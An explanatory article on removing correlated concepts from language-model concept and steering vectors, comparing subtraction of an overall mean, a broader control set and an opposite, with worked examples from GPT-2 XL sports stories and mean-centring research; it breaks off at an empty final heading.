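# Removing a correlated concept from a feature vector by subtracting the mean of a broader control set

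## Concept directions and the correlated concepts they pick up

A concept direction is a vector that represents a concept, such as sports or anger, in the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text or images. Researchers use these vectors, also called feature vectors or concept vectors, to detect a concept inside a model or to push the model's output towards it. A simple way to get one is to average over examples of the concept, but the average also includes whatever else the examples have in common. For example, averaging over stories about sports gives a vector that mixes "sports" with "stories". One remedy is to subtract the average over a broader control set, in this case stories of every kind, which shares the unwanted concept and mostly lacks the wanted one. How well this can work depends on how the two concepts are related, and "correlated" can mean quite different things.

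### From examples to a direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation, which can be treated as a vector with one dimension per number. GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model used as the running example here, has 1,600 numbers per token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers pass information through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, this vector encodes little more than the current token at the first layer. By the last layer, a single matrix multiplication is enough to turn it into a prediction of the next token.

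Concept directions rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in activation space and that an activation is roughly a sum of them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)·w₁ + ρ₂(x)·w₂ + … + ρₙ(x)·wₙ

where h(x) is the activation for a text x, each w is the direction of one concept, and each ρ(x) is the amount of that concept in the text. The hypothesis comes in a weak form (some concepts work this way) and a strong form (all do). A survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, finds much more support for the weak one. There are known exceptions: *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists quantities that vary along curves and concepts that spread over several dimensions.

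If the hypothesis holds for these concepts, averaging over a target set (the examples that show the wanted concept) gives the same sum with each ρ(x) replaced by its average over the set. A concept that appears in only a few stories, such as rain, contributes little. A concept that every example shares stays at full strength however many examples there are, and it is a confound if it is unwanted.

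There is also an offset. Activations do not scatter around zero; in any given layer their mean is large. ojorgensen (2023), in *Understanding Counterbalanced Subtractions for Better Activation Additions*, therefore writes the average over sports stories as three parts:

x_sports = sports + stories + centre

Here "centre" is the overall mean, the average activation over a large sample of general text. This mean is large enough that the raw averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories favour almost the same output words.

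Later work has used this recipe on a much larger scale. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 short stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each of 171 emotions. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and then subtracted the mean across emotions. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 stories on each side. The researchers also checked how many stories a direction needs. Two directions computed from separate batches of eight stories per side agreed poorly, while directions from two halves of the full set were nearly identical. This check measures noise, but a perfectly reproducible direction can still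 include a correlated concept, because a confound that runs through all the stories will be in both halves.

An older method trains a classifier instead of averaging. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it for image networks in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To find a "striped" direction, they collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, fit a flat boundary between the two sets' activations, and take the perpendicular to that boundary. The classifier can use any difference between the two sets, so this direction picks up confounds too.

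### Probing, steering and the logit lens

Researchers usually compare two vectors a and b by computing their cosine, which is the dot product a·b divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Probing means measuring how far an activation points along a concept direction. Scherbakov and colleagues compute the cosine between the activation and the direction at every token, and where it is high, the concept is probably present. Steering means adding the direction to the activations while the model generates text. They scale the added vector to 0.1 to 0.5 times the length of a typical activation at the same layer, which keeps the steering strength comparable across models.

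One can also read a direction as a list of words. The last step of a language model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score (a logit) to every token in the vocabulary. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT*, applied that step to activations from the middle layers of GPT-2 and got sensible guesses at the next word, a method called the logit lens. It probably works because each layer adds a modest change to the same running vector, so middle and late layers use roughly the same coordinates. Applied to a concept direction, the lens lists the tokens whose scores the direction raises most. For the "desperate" direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" near the top. If the top tokens for a supposed sports direction were words that suit any story, that would hint at a confound.

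The logit lens gives only a hint, though. nostalgebraist warned that it shows part of what an activation contains and often yields nonsense in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows a GPT-Neo model for which it gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. The Jacobian lens, from the global workspace paper, corrects for the change of coordinates between layers by measuring the average effect of an activation on later output. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. However, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* found the Jacobian lens roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens on GPT-2 by median token rank, so the logit lens remains the sensible tool for the running example.

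A direction with a good word list often works for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.91, across five models, between a logit-lens score and how steerable a concept is. But a direction that works for steering may not have a good word list. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that steer a model even though the logit lens does not decode them.

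### Three meanings of "correlated"

Sports and stories are correlated in this sample only because someone chose to collect stories. A sample of match reports, rulebooks and league tables would have covered sports without stories.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows that the choice of examples can create such a link by itself. In Amazon reviews, first-person wording ("I", "my") is about equally common in negative (66%) and positive (68%) reviews. Klein resampled the training reviews so that first-person wording went with negative sentiment 90% of the time, then trained sentiment probes on them. Adding or removing a first-person reference then typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap between negative and positive reviews. With balanced training data, nearly all of this effect disappeared.

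Beard and necktie, which co-occur in photographs of men, are a harder case. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) uses them as an example of concepts whose computed directions overlap. Part of the overlap may come from the sample, as with sports and stories. But a network trained on such photographs may itself have learned overlapping directions for the two concepts. In that case, a balanced sample that included bearded men with open collars and clean-shaven men in neckties would still produce two vectors with a positive cosine.

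The clearest evidence that this kind of overlap can exist in the network itself comes from small networks whose directions are known rather than estimated. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it, on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to appear together got overlapping directions. For example, the direction for "Christmas" overlapped with the one for "December", which was useful because the presence of one word helped to reconstruct the other. The clustering was strongest when the network had little room or when training penalised large weights. An autoencoder trained on word lists is very different from a language model, but Klein found similar evidence in language models. In restaurant reviews, the directions for good service and good food had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 when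 computed so that one did not stand in for the other. Some of the best probes for service still responded to food after training on balanced data.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) trained image networks on three versions of a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes. When colour and shape were independent, the directions for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine between the two directions became slightly positive, and when red and triangle appeared only together, it came close to the cosine of a concept with itself. The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because the random images used for comparison resembled each network's training images, so the link between red and triangle was probably in the sample as well as in the network.

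Sports and competition are correlated in another way. Competition is part of what most people mean by sport, though not all of it, since a solitary morning swim still counts. This correlation doesn't need to be corrected with balanced sampling, because a "sports" direction with all competition removed would represent something odd, perhaps physical exertion with equipment. Nicolson and colleagues make a similar point about blue and the sky, which they call inherently linked.

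Some evidence suggests that concept vectors reflect which concepts contain which. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between a general concept and a more specific one, such as mammal and dog, and finds that the difference between the two vectors is roughly perpendicular to the general one. Taken at face value, this means "dog" is "mammal" plus a separate remainder, and the mammal part makes up about half of the squared length of "dog" (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Removing that part would leave only what sets dogs apart from other mammals, rather than the full concept "dog".

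But the pattern does not hold for mathematical structures. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) finds that a mathematical concept and its parent are nearly perpendicular, just like unrelated concepts, and that the vectors predict which concept contains the other only about as well as chance. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reproduces the pattern with vectors fitted only to counts of which words appear together, so the pattern need not reflect an understanding of categories. Researchers therefore cannot use a cosine to determine whether competition belongs in the sports direction or contaminates it, and have to decide what the direction is supposed to mean.

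Of the three relations, only co-occurrence in the examples is clearly an artefact of the data. Overlap is a property of the model, even if it began as co-occurrence in the training text, and shared meaning is a property of the concepts.

### What goes wrong with a mixed direction

A probe built on a direction that mixes two correlated concepts responds to both. For example, a "sports" probe that also contains "stories" will give some score to a bedtime story about a rabbit. Klein's restaurant-review test used Qwen2.5-7B and training data in which good food and good service went together 90% of the time. Rewriting only the food sentence moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between bad and good service, for probes whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the best probe's.

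Even perfect accuracy doesn't rule out a confound, because a score can depend on a correlated concept without making any errors. Klein proves this by comparing two scores, T and T + αN, where T is 1 if the service is good and 0 if not, N is the same for the food, and 0 < α < 1. The second score is at least 1 for every good-service review and at most α for every bad-service review, so it ranks the reviews as perfectly as T does, even though it also changes with the food.

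The same fault misleads people who use directions to audit a model. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) tested a skin-cancer classifier for reliance on a microscope-lens artefact that had never appeared in its training images. As they paired the artefact with melanoma more often in the test images, the share of importance that a standard probe assigned to it rose to as much as 12%, even though the classifier had not changed. Nicolson and colleagues had a similar false alarm when a score suggested that their network used "red" to recognise striped triangles. The network recognised those triangles perfectly, which made this unlikely, and the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" directions explained the score.

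Steering with a mixed direction adds the confound to the output. Adding the "sports" average to a model that is writing a news report may make it drift into narrative. Erogullari and colleagues illustrate the same problem in images, where steering a face towards "necktie" can also add a moustache. The effect can be large. For ten concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares ordinary examples with a skewed set in which about 90% came from one group of topics. Mean-subtracted steering vectors from the skewed set pointed mostly along the topic direction (cosine 0.849), and their steering score was 0.306, down from 0.565 with the ordinary examples. Using known topic labels to remove the topic component raised the score to 0.583, which is strong evidence that the topic caused the drop.

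Sometimes the confound is the answer itself. A popular way to improve a model's reasoning is to steer it with the difference between its average activation on problems it gets right and its average on problems it gets wrong. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines this method on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If most of the mistakes fall on questions with the same correct answer, the resulting direction also captures the difference between two answers, and steering with it can push the model towards one of them whatever the question.

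## Subtracting an overall mean, a broader control set or an opposite

In the post that introduced the sports-and-stories example, ojorgensen distinguished three kinds of subtraction that earlier work had treated as one. Each subtracts a second vector from the average over the target set. They differ in which texts the second vector comes from, and therefore in what remains after the subtraction.

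| Second vector | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean (general text of every kind) | x_sports − centre | sports + stories |
| Mean of a broader control set | x_sports − x_stories | sports |
| Activation or mean for an opposite | x_love − x_hate | love − hate |

Subtracting the overall mean removes the offset that all activations share. It also removes a little of the story component, because general text includes some stories, but most of that component stays. Subtracting the mean over stories of every kind removes the same offset. It also removes the story component, provided that this component is equally strong in both sets and that the control set contains little sport.

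Subtracting an opposite cancels whatever the two concepts share, but it also makes the result depend on the opposite. A probe built on love − hate gives a text a higher score if it has more love or less hate, and the score alone does not show which. Less hate is the same as more love only if the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions. The subtraction can also remove part of the concept itself. Love and hate are both strong feelings about someone, and most people would count that shared part, which the subtraction cancels, as part of love.

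### "Love" minus "Hate"

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) give the best-known example of subtracting an opposite in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, needs only two prompts. They run "Love" and "Hate" through the model, subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer, and steer with the difference. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but it wrote a declaration of love when they added the love vector.

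They define the second prompt as the opposite of the wanted property and give "hate or indifference" as examples. These two choices should produce different vectors, because love minus indifference would keep the strong feeling that love minus hate cancels.

Turner and colleagues did not always subtract an opposite prompt. In their main tests, which were on the topic of weddings, they subtracted the activations for a blank prompt. A blank prompt has no topic, so this is closer to subtracting an overall mean. At the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of the steered texts were about weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. Another of their wedding vectors subtracts "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from the same sentence without the negation. In the example they print, the model steered with this vector still talks about a wedding, even though both sentences mention weddings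 and much of the topic might be expected to cancel. It is hard to tell from the wording of two prompts what their difference will contain.

The original reason for subtracting anything was that, in early experiments, paired additions seemed to damage the model's abilities less than unpaired ones, though this evidence probably did not come from "Love" and "Hate". ojorgensen suspected that much of the benefit came from removing the common offset. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out that any difference of two means removes this offset automatically, because a constant present in both terms cancels. The success of "Love" minus "Hate" is therefore weak evidence that "less hate" contributes anything.

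### The common offset

Researchers call the uneven spread of activations anisotropy. If activations pointed in all directions equally, the cosine similarity between two random ones would average about 0. In many language models the average is well above 0, because every activation includes the same large vector.

A shared vector of this kind makes unrelated concepts look alike. Suppose the offset has length 10, and two unrelated concepts each add a vector of length 2, perpendicular to the offset and to each other. The cosine between the two raw averages is then 100/104, or about 0.96. Centring (subtracting the overall mean) reduces it to 0.

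Subtracting an overall mean predates today's language models. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, studied word embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector whatever the sentence. In every set of embeddings they tested, the mean vector's length was between about a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. They subtracted this mean and then projected out the few directions along which the remaining vectors varied most, which mainly encoded how common a word is. The processed vectors did better on several tests, with an average improvement of 4% on 21 datasets that compare the meanings of sentences. These gains come from both steps together, so they do not show how much subtracting the mean achieves by itself.

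The gain on word analogies was only 0.4%. Mu and Viswanath suggest this is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels part of what all words share. Subtracting "Hate" from "Love" also cancels part of what they share.

Mu and Viswanath also discuss a method that is closer to using a broader control set. Arora and colleagues (2017) computed the main direction within a single dataset of sentences and projected it out of each sentence, instead of subtracting a mean. Mu and Viswanath note that this direction may encode what news articles have in common in a dataset of headlines, or what tweets have in common in a dataset of tweets. Like subtracting a control set's mean, this method removes what one collection of texts shares, rather than what all language shares.

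Explanations of the offset have changed since then. According to *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers in 2019 thought that embeddings occupied a narrow cone. In 2021 Biś and colleagues showed that embeddings spread almost evenly around a centre that has shifted away from zero. Subtracting a mean corrects such a shift, but it would not widen a cone. Researchers in 2025 traced the shift to Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and found that the shift starts in the output embeddings, the vectors that make up the unembedding matrix.

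ojorgensen offered a different guess for the residual stream. Before a layer reads the stream, a step called LayerNorm rescales each activation to a standard length. Without an offset, a mildly loving activation and an intensely loving one would point the same way and become identical after rescaling. Adding a fixed offset to both makes them point in different directions, so the difference in strength survives. Nobody has to choose between the two explanations, since they concern different vectors.

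The offset may not be a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) describes more recent arguments that anisotropy, which early work treated as a pathology, may reflect a useful compression that helps models generalise. Anisotropy also varies greatly between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the embeddings of six modern language models and finds GPT-OSS-120B's about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic set. Researchers usually remove the offset before comparing directions. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) compute all their measures after centring, partly because a few dimensions can dominate a similarity score while contributing little to what the model does.

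An overall mean also depends on what goes into it. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors* compares activations for text and images in models that handle both. Averaging all the activations together would have pulled the mean towards whichever type had more examples, so the paper uses the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. It first rescales every activation to the same length, because in one model the text activations were about 19 times as long as the image activations.

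### Sports stories in GPT-2 XL

To compare these subtractions, ojorgensen used ChatGPT to write short stories, about eight lines long, with 200 for a genre. The next step was to average GPT-2 XL's activations over each genre at layer 29 of 48 and apply the logit lens to the results. The post lists the eight tokens that each vector favours most:

| Vector | Top tokens |
|---|---|
| Raw average, any of the three genres | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful, vast, larger (the eighth differs) |
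| Fantasy − overall mean | Elven, warrior, jewel, enchantment, realms, magical, Celestial, Primordial |
| Science fiction − overall mean | cosmic, interstellar, asteroid, disemb, dimensional, Celestial, wasteland, explorer |
| Sports − overall mean | swirling, clenched, sto, pounding, flames, longing, clasp, grit |
| Sports − all stories | applause, clinch, cheering, spectators, scoreboard, clin, Wembley, announcer |

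The raw averages do not distinguish the genres, but subtracting the overall mean makes fantasy and science fiction recognisable. Sports is less clear, because "clenched", "pounding" and "grit" suit the climax of a story about a match but would also suit a battle or a romance. When ojorgensen instead subtracted the mean over stories of different genres, the list changed to things one would see or hear at a stadium. We would expect this if the subtraction removed "stories" and left "sports".

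ojorgensen called this evidence anecdotal, and there is a further problem with it. The later paper on the method prints the same three centred lists, word for word, but labels them as layer 1. For layer 29 it gives a different centred list for sports: "exhilar", "victorious", "triumph", "cheering" and "triumphant". One of the two labels must be wrong. If the post's is the wrong one, the weak sports list came from a much earlier layer, and part of the apparent improvement may be due to the change of layer instead of the change of control set. "Triumph" and "victorious" are already fairly good words for sport. They still read more like the end of a sports story than "scoreboard" and "Wembley" do, so the broader control set may have helped, but by less than the post suggests.

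The post also includes one steering example for each kind of subtraction. Adding the Shakespeare average minus the overall mean to GPT-2 Small turned a sentence about a girl and a goose into mock-archaic verse. To subtract an opposite, ojorgensen used fantasy minus sports. Given a sentence about a boy kicking a football, GPT-2 Small originally continued with a trip to the gym, but after steering it wrote that the boy met a magical creature at a lake.

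The remaining example is meant to show a feature isolated with a broader control set, but its description is inconsistent. The text describes the vector as science fiction minus stories, while the settings line gives science fiction minus sports, which would also add "less sport". With either vector, the example could not show that "stories" had been removed, because the prompt begins by introducing a story and the model would have written one anyway. The output, about a galactic war in 2040, shows only that the vector contained science fiction.

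### The mean-centring paper

In December 2023 the first of these subtractions became a method with a name. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the overall mean from the average over any target set, and credited Mu and Viswanath with the inspiration. They write each activation in the target set as

xᵢ = αᵢ·f + b + vᵢ

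where f is the direction for the behaviour that the examples show, αᵢ is its strength in example i, b is the common offset, and vᵢ is noise, meaning whatever is particular to that example. If the noise is independent and centred on zero, it averages out over many examples and leaves α·f + b, where α is the average strength. The mean over general text approximates b, so subtracting it leaves the direction f.

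This model has no term for a confound. The noise covers only what the examples do not share, so anything they all share ends up in f. For sports stories, f is "sports + stories". Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to reproduce whatever a dataset has in common, so it was reasonable for them to keep everything. Someone who wants "sports" alone would also need to subtract the mean of all stories, which they did not test.

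In their first experiment, they gave GPT-2 Small the first halves of 95 toxic comments, steered its continuations in several ways, and scored the results with separate classifiers for toxicity and positive sentiment. The best vector on both scores was the average over 500 short loving texts minus the overall mean, which came from 200 documents. It beat the same loving average without the mean subtracted, so removing the offset clearly helped. It also beat "Love" minus "Hate", but this comparison is less informative because one vector came from 500 texts and the other from two words. The difference may have little to do with which vector they subtracted.

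Jorgensen and colleagues also tried a centred average of ordinary non-toxic comments, which reduced toxicity without making the text much more positive. Loving texts are warm as well as free of insults, and centring keeps both features. Using non-toxic comments instead gave a vector with much less of the warmth. Changing the target set is therefore another way to deal with a confound, if suitable examples exist.

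The second experiment used story genres, which have no obvious opposites. Jorgensen and colleagues cut stories in half, had GPT-2 Small write the next 80 tokens, and steered it from fantasy towards science fiction, from sports towards fantasy, and from science fiction towards sports. In all three cases, words typical of the new genre became more common and those typical of the old one rarer. They also gave Llama-2 7B the football sentence from the post and steered it with a centred fantasy vector. In its continuation, the boy found a magical fairy in the garden. The text moved away from football even though they had not subtracted a sports vector, but a single example from a different model is weak evidence.

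Both the prompts and the desired outputs were stories, so a leftover "stories" component could not have hurt the scores. The word-counting method could hide other confounds. For each genre, the researchers counted word stems that appeared at least twice in its stories and never in the other sets. For sports, these can include words about sweat and suspense as well as words about sport. The samples in the appendix suggest that this matters. Of the five continuations steered from science fiction towards sports, none mentions a sport, and most have swords, war or fighting instead. These results fit a vector dominated by physical struggle and high emotion, which sports stories share with many others, but five samples from a small model are weak evidence.

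The clearest measurements are for function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. A function vector makes a model carry out a task, such as naming the capital of a country, without instructions or examples in the prompt. The simplest way to compute one is to average activations over prompts that contain worked examples of the task. Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the overall mean from such averages in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At layer 15, accuracy over six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, while accuracy improved only slightly on antonyms, capitalization, past tenses and plurals.

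Centring improved accuracy at most layers of GPT-J. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where the offset was largest, so they measured the average cosine between activations at each layer, but this did not predict where centring worked. The offset also differed between models. It was present at every layer of the GPT-2 models, though small in the early layers of the two largest, and it was substantial in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. It was much smaller in the Llama-2 models. An overall mean may therefore matter less in some models than the GPT-2 lists suggest, but a confound from the target set would remain a problem even in a model with no offset.

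### Later versions

Later researchers have often subtracted the mean of a broader set without describing it that way. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) call subtracting the full dataset's mean "a common heuristic" when no matched counterexamples are available. They studied habits of reasoning models, such as backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. They generated 500 chains of reasoning, had GPT-4o label the sentences, averaged the activations around the sentences that showed a given habit, and subtracted the full dataset's mean. Adding the backtracking vector made three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 backtrack more on new problems, and subtracting it made them backtrack less.

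Venhoff and colleagues call the second vector the overall mean, but their dataset consists entirely of reasoning, so in the terms used here it is the mean of a broader control set. Subtracting it should remove whatever is common to step-by-step reasoning along with the offset. Subtracting a mean over general web text would have left in what reasoning texts have in common. The control set also contains the backtracking sentences, but this mainly makes the difference shorter, and Venhoff and colleagues rescale their vectors afterwards. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) uses the same method for backtracking.

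The baseline can be much smaller. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) computes a direction for a word by subtracting the mean activation over 100 other words from the model's activation for that word. This removes what the model computes for any word in that setting, which an average over running text might miss. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* instead centres on the grand mean of a family of concepts.

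The choice of baseline doesn't affect the difference between two directions that share it. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) defines each steering vector as the mean activation under one condition minus the overall mean. Subtracting one of these vectors from another cancels the overall mean and leaves the difference between the two conditions' mean activations.

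Sometimes a researcher wants less of the other concept. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) tried to weaken the coding ability of Llama 2 7B Chat while preserving its ability with ordinary text. They averaged activations over 5,000 samples of each and steered with the text average minus the code average. They cited earlier work by Jorgensen and colleagues as a reason to add the text average instead of only subtracting the code average. Mild steering reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next token by 10% on code and 3% on text. Stronger steering at layer 15 reduced it by 40% on code and 20% on text, so the vector also interfered with abilities that code and ordinary text share.

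## When the unwanted concept cancels

Subtracting the mean over stories of every kind should turn "sports + stories" into "sports". ojorgensen justified this in one line, by assuming the mean over all stories contains only the story component and the common offset. No real collection of stories meets this assumption, because some of the stories are about sport, and sports stories differ from other stories in more than their subject. The method can still work under weaker assumptions, and writing them out shows what remains in the vector when one fails.

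### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The mean activation over a set of texts is a sum of concept parts. Each part is a concept's direction multiplied by the average amount of that concept in the set.
2. The target set and the control set contain the same average amount of the confound.
3. The control set contains less of the target concept than the target set does.
4. Everything else is equally common in both sets, or varies at random from text to text and averages out.

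Let w be the direction of the target concept and u the direction of the confound. The target set contains an average amount t₁ of the target concept and c₁ of the confound, and the control set contains t₂ and c₂. The two means are then

mean of target set = t₁·w + c₁·u + r₁ + e₁

mean of control set = t₂·w + c₂·u + r₂ + e₂

Here r stands for whatever else the texts in a set tend to contain, including the common offset. The last term, e, is sampling noise, which depends on the particular texts that the researcher happened to collect. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

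difference = (t₁ − t₂)·w + (c₁ − c₂)·u + (r₁ − r₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

Subtracting the control mean leaves only the differences between the two sets. If both sets contain the same amount of the confound (c₁ = c₂), it cancels, however strong it is. The target concept remains as long as t₁ is larger than t₂, so the control set can contain some of it.

In practice the amounts will not match exactly, and a mismatch matters more when the confound is strong. Suppose the control set has 10% less of the confound than the target set. If the target set has 3 units of the confound, subtraction leaves 0.3, which is small compared with a gap of 1.8 in the target concept. If it has 30 units, subtraction leaves 3, and the confound dominates the vector.

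How much the leftover confound matters depends on its size relative to the gap in the target concept. If w and u are perpendicular, have length 1, and nothing else is left over, the cosine between the difference and w is

cosine = g / √(g² + k²)

where g is the gap in the target concept and k is the gap in the confound. A confound gap a third as large as the target gap gives a cosine of 0.95. If the gaps are equal, the cosine is 0.71.

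If the directions for two concepts overlap, as those for beard and necktie may, even perfectly balanced sets do not remove the overlap. Subtracting the means gives w, which still points partly along u.

The derivation takes the first premise for granted, although it is an empirical claim about neural networks and could be false.

### A worked example

Suppose that sports, stories and male characters have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that sports stories have male characters more often than other stories do. The table shows made-up average amounts for three sets of texts, followed by the two differences. It leaves out the offset that all three sets share, because it cancels in the differences.

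| | Sports | Stories | Male characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports stories | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stories of every kind | 0.2 | 3 | 0.4 |
| General text | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sports stories − stories of every kind | 1.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sports stories − general text | 1.96 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Subtracting the mean over all stories gives (1.8, 0, 0.6). Its length is √(1.8² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.90, so its cosine with the sports direction is 1.8/1.90 ≈ 0.95. Subtracting the mean over general text gives (1.96, 2.7, 0.8), whose length is about 3.43, and the cosine falls to 0.57. This vector has a slightly larger sports component than the first, but it points more towards stories (cosine 0.79) than towards sport.

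Neither subtraction fully removes the male-character component. Stories of every kind have some male characters, so subtracting their mean reduces this component from 1 to 0.6. The rest remains because the control stories don't have the same mix of characters as the sports stories. Subtracting the mean of a broader set removes a confound only to the extent that the set also contains it.

The male-character part even becomes a larger share of the vector when we subtract all stories instead of general text. Researchers usually rescale a direction before steering with it. At a length of 10, the vector made by subtracting all stories adds 9.5 of sport and 3.2 of male characters, while the one made by subtracting general text adds 5.7 of sport, 7.9 of stories and 2.3 of male characters. Subtracting all stories reduces the male-character part per unit of sport from 0.41 to 0.33, but someone who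 steers with each vector at the same length could notice more men in the output after the correction than before it.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes a similar case in image generation, where an age direction is computed from pairs of prompts such as "a young woman" and "an old man". Both prompts describe a photograph of a person, so that shared content cancels. Gender differs along with age, so steering with this direction changes both.

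### Making the amounts equal

Researchers who generate their own examples can balance some confounds by design. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated part of Sofroniew and colleagues' emotion study on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 new stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in total. Every emotion has the same mixture of topics, so subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions should remove the average effect of topic.

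This balances only what the researcher listed. A model's stories about grief may have older characters, quieter settings and shorter sentences than its stories about joy, even when the topic is the same. Scherbakov and colleagues object to generating each emotion's stories independently because the resulting vector can also capture differences in topic, register and plot.

The paper's own dataset, Feature Stories, balances more of the unwanted concepts. Each of its 1,036 concepts is paired with an opposite. For each genre and language, the generating model writes a shared setup with a protagonist and some constraints, then uses it to write one story for the concept and one for the opposite. With five languages, ten genres, ten setups and two generating models, each concept has 1,000 stories, and so does its opposite. The two stories in a pair have the same cast, so the male-character part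 of the worked example would probably cancel. The drawback is that the direction also contains "less of the opposite", as with love minus hate.

Sometimes the confound is so closely tied to the target that balancing the sets requires changing which examples go into them. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, success on a "contradiction" question meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so the vector for better reasoning captured the difference between the two answers. One remedy listed in the paper is to balance the question types within both the successes and the failures, so that each answer is equally common in both sets.

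Computing the direction differently does not solve this problem. The same paper also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Steering with the result reduced accuracy on the entailment questions to 44.2%. The imbalance was in the examples, so it also affected the direction that PCA found.

PCA can also fail where averaging succeeds. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the activations of the two texts in every pair differ by exactly the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector. PCA on the differences finds nothing, because the differences do not vary. If the texts vary more in some other respect, PCA on the activations can return a direction nearly perpendicular to the right one. The four premises therefore support subtracting means, but not every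 method that uses the same pairs.

### Target examples in the control set

A collection of stories of every kind will usually include some sports stories. These shorten the vector left after the subtraction but don't remove the sports concept the researcher wants.

To see this, suppose that a share p of the control set consists of examples like those in the target set. Write T for the mean of the target examples and O for the mean of the other examples in the control set. The control set's mean is then p·T + (1 − p)·O, and the difference is

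T − [p·T + (1 − p)·O] = (1 − p)·(T − O)

This vector is 1 − p times the one we would get by removing all the target examples from the control set, so its direction is the same for any p below 1. The proof uses only arithmetic on averages, so it does not require activations to be sums of concept parts.

The worked example fits this pattern if one in ten stories in the control set is a sports story and the others contain no sport. The others then have average amounts of 0, 3 and about 0.33. Subtracting these from the averages for the sports stories gives (2, 0, 0.67), and multiplying by 0.9 gives (1.8, 0, 0.6) again. Even if half the control set were sports stories, the vector would point in the same direction, but it would be half as long as without them. Researchers usually rescale the vector anyway, so they gain little from finding and deleting the sports stories in the control set.

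The unwanted concept may not cancel if the target examples in the control set differ from those in the target set, because the proof assumes they are similar. For example, if all the sports stories in the control set were about women's teams, they would lower the control set's average for male characters and leave a larger male-character part in the difference.

The other exception arises when the control set includes a fresh sample of sports stories. The wanted part then shrinks but the noise does not, which could make the direction unreliable when there are few stories and p is large. If the control set instead includes the target set itself, the noise from those stories shrinks by the same factor as the wanted part, so the computed direction is exactly the same.

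### Subtracting a grand mean

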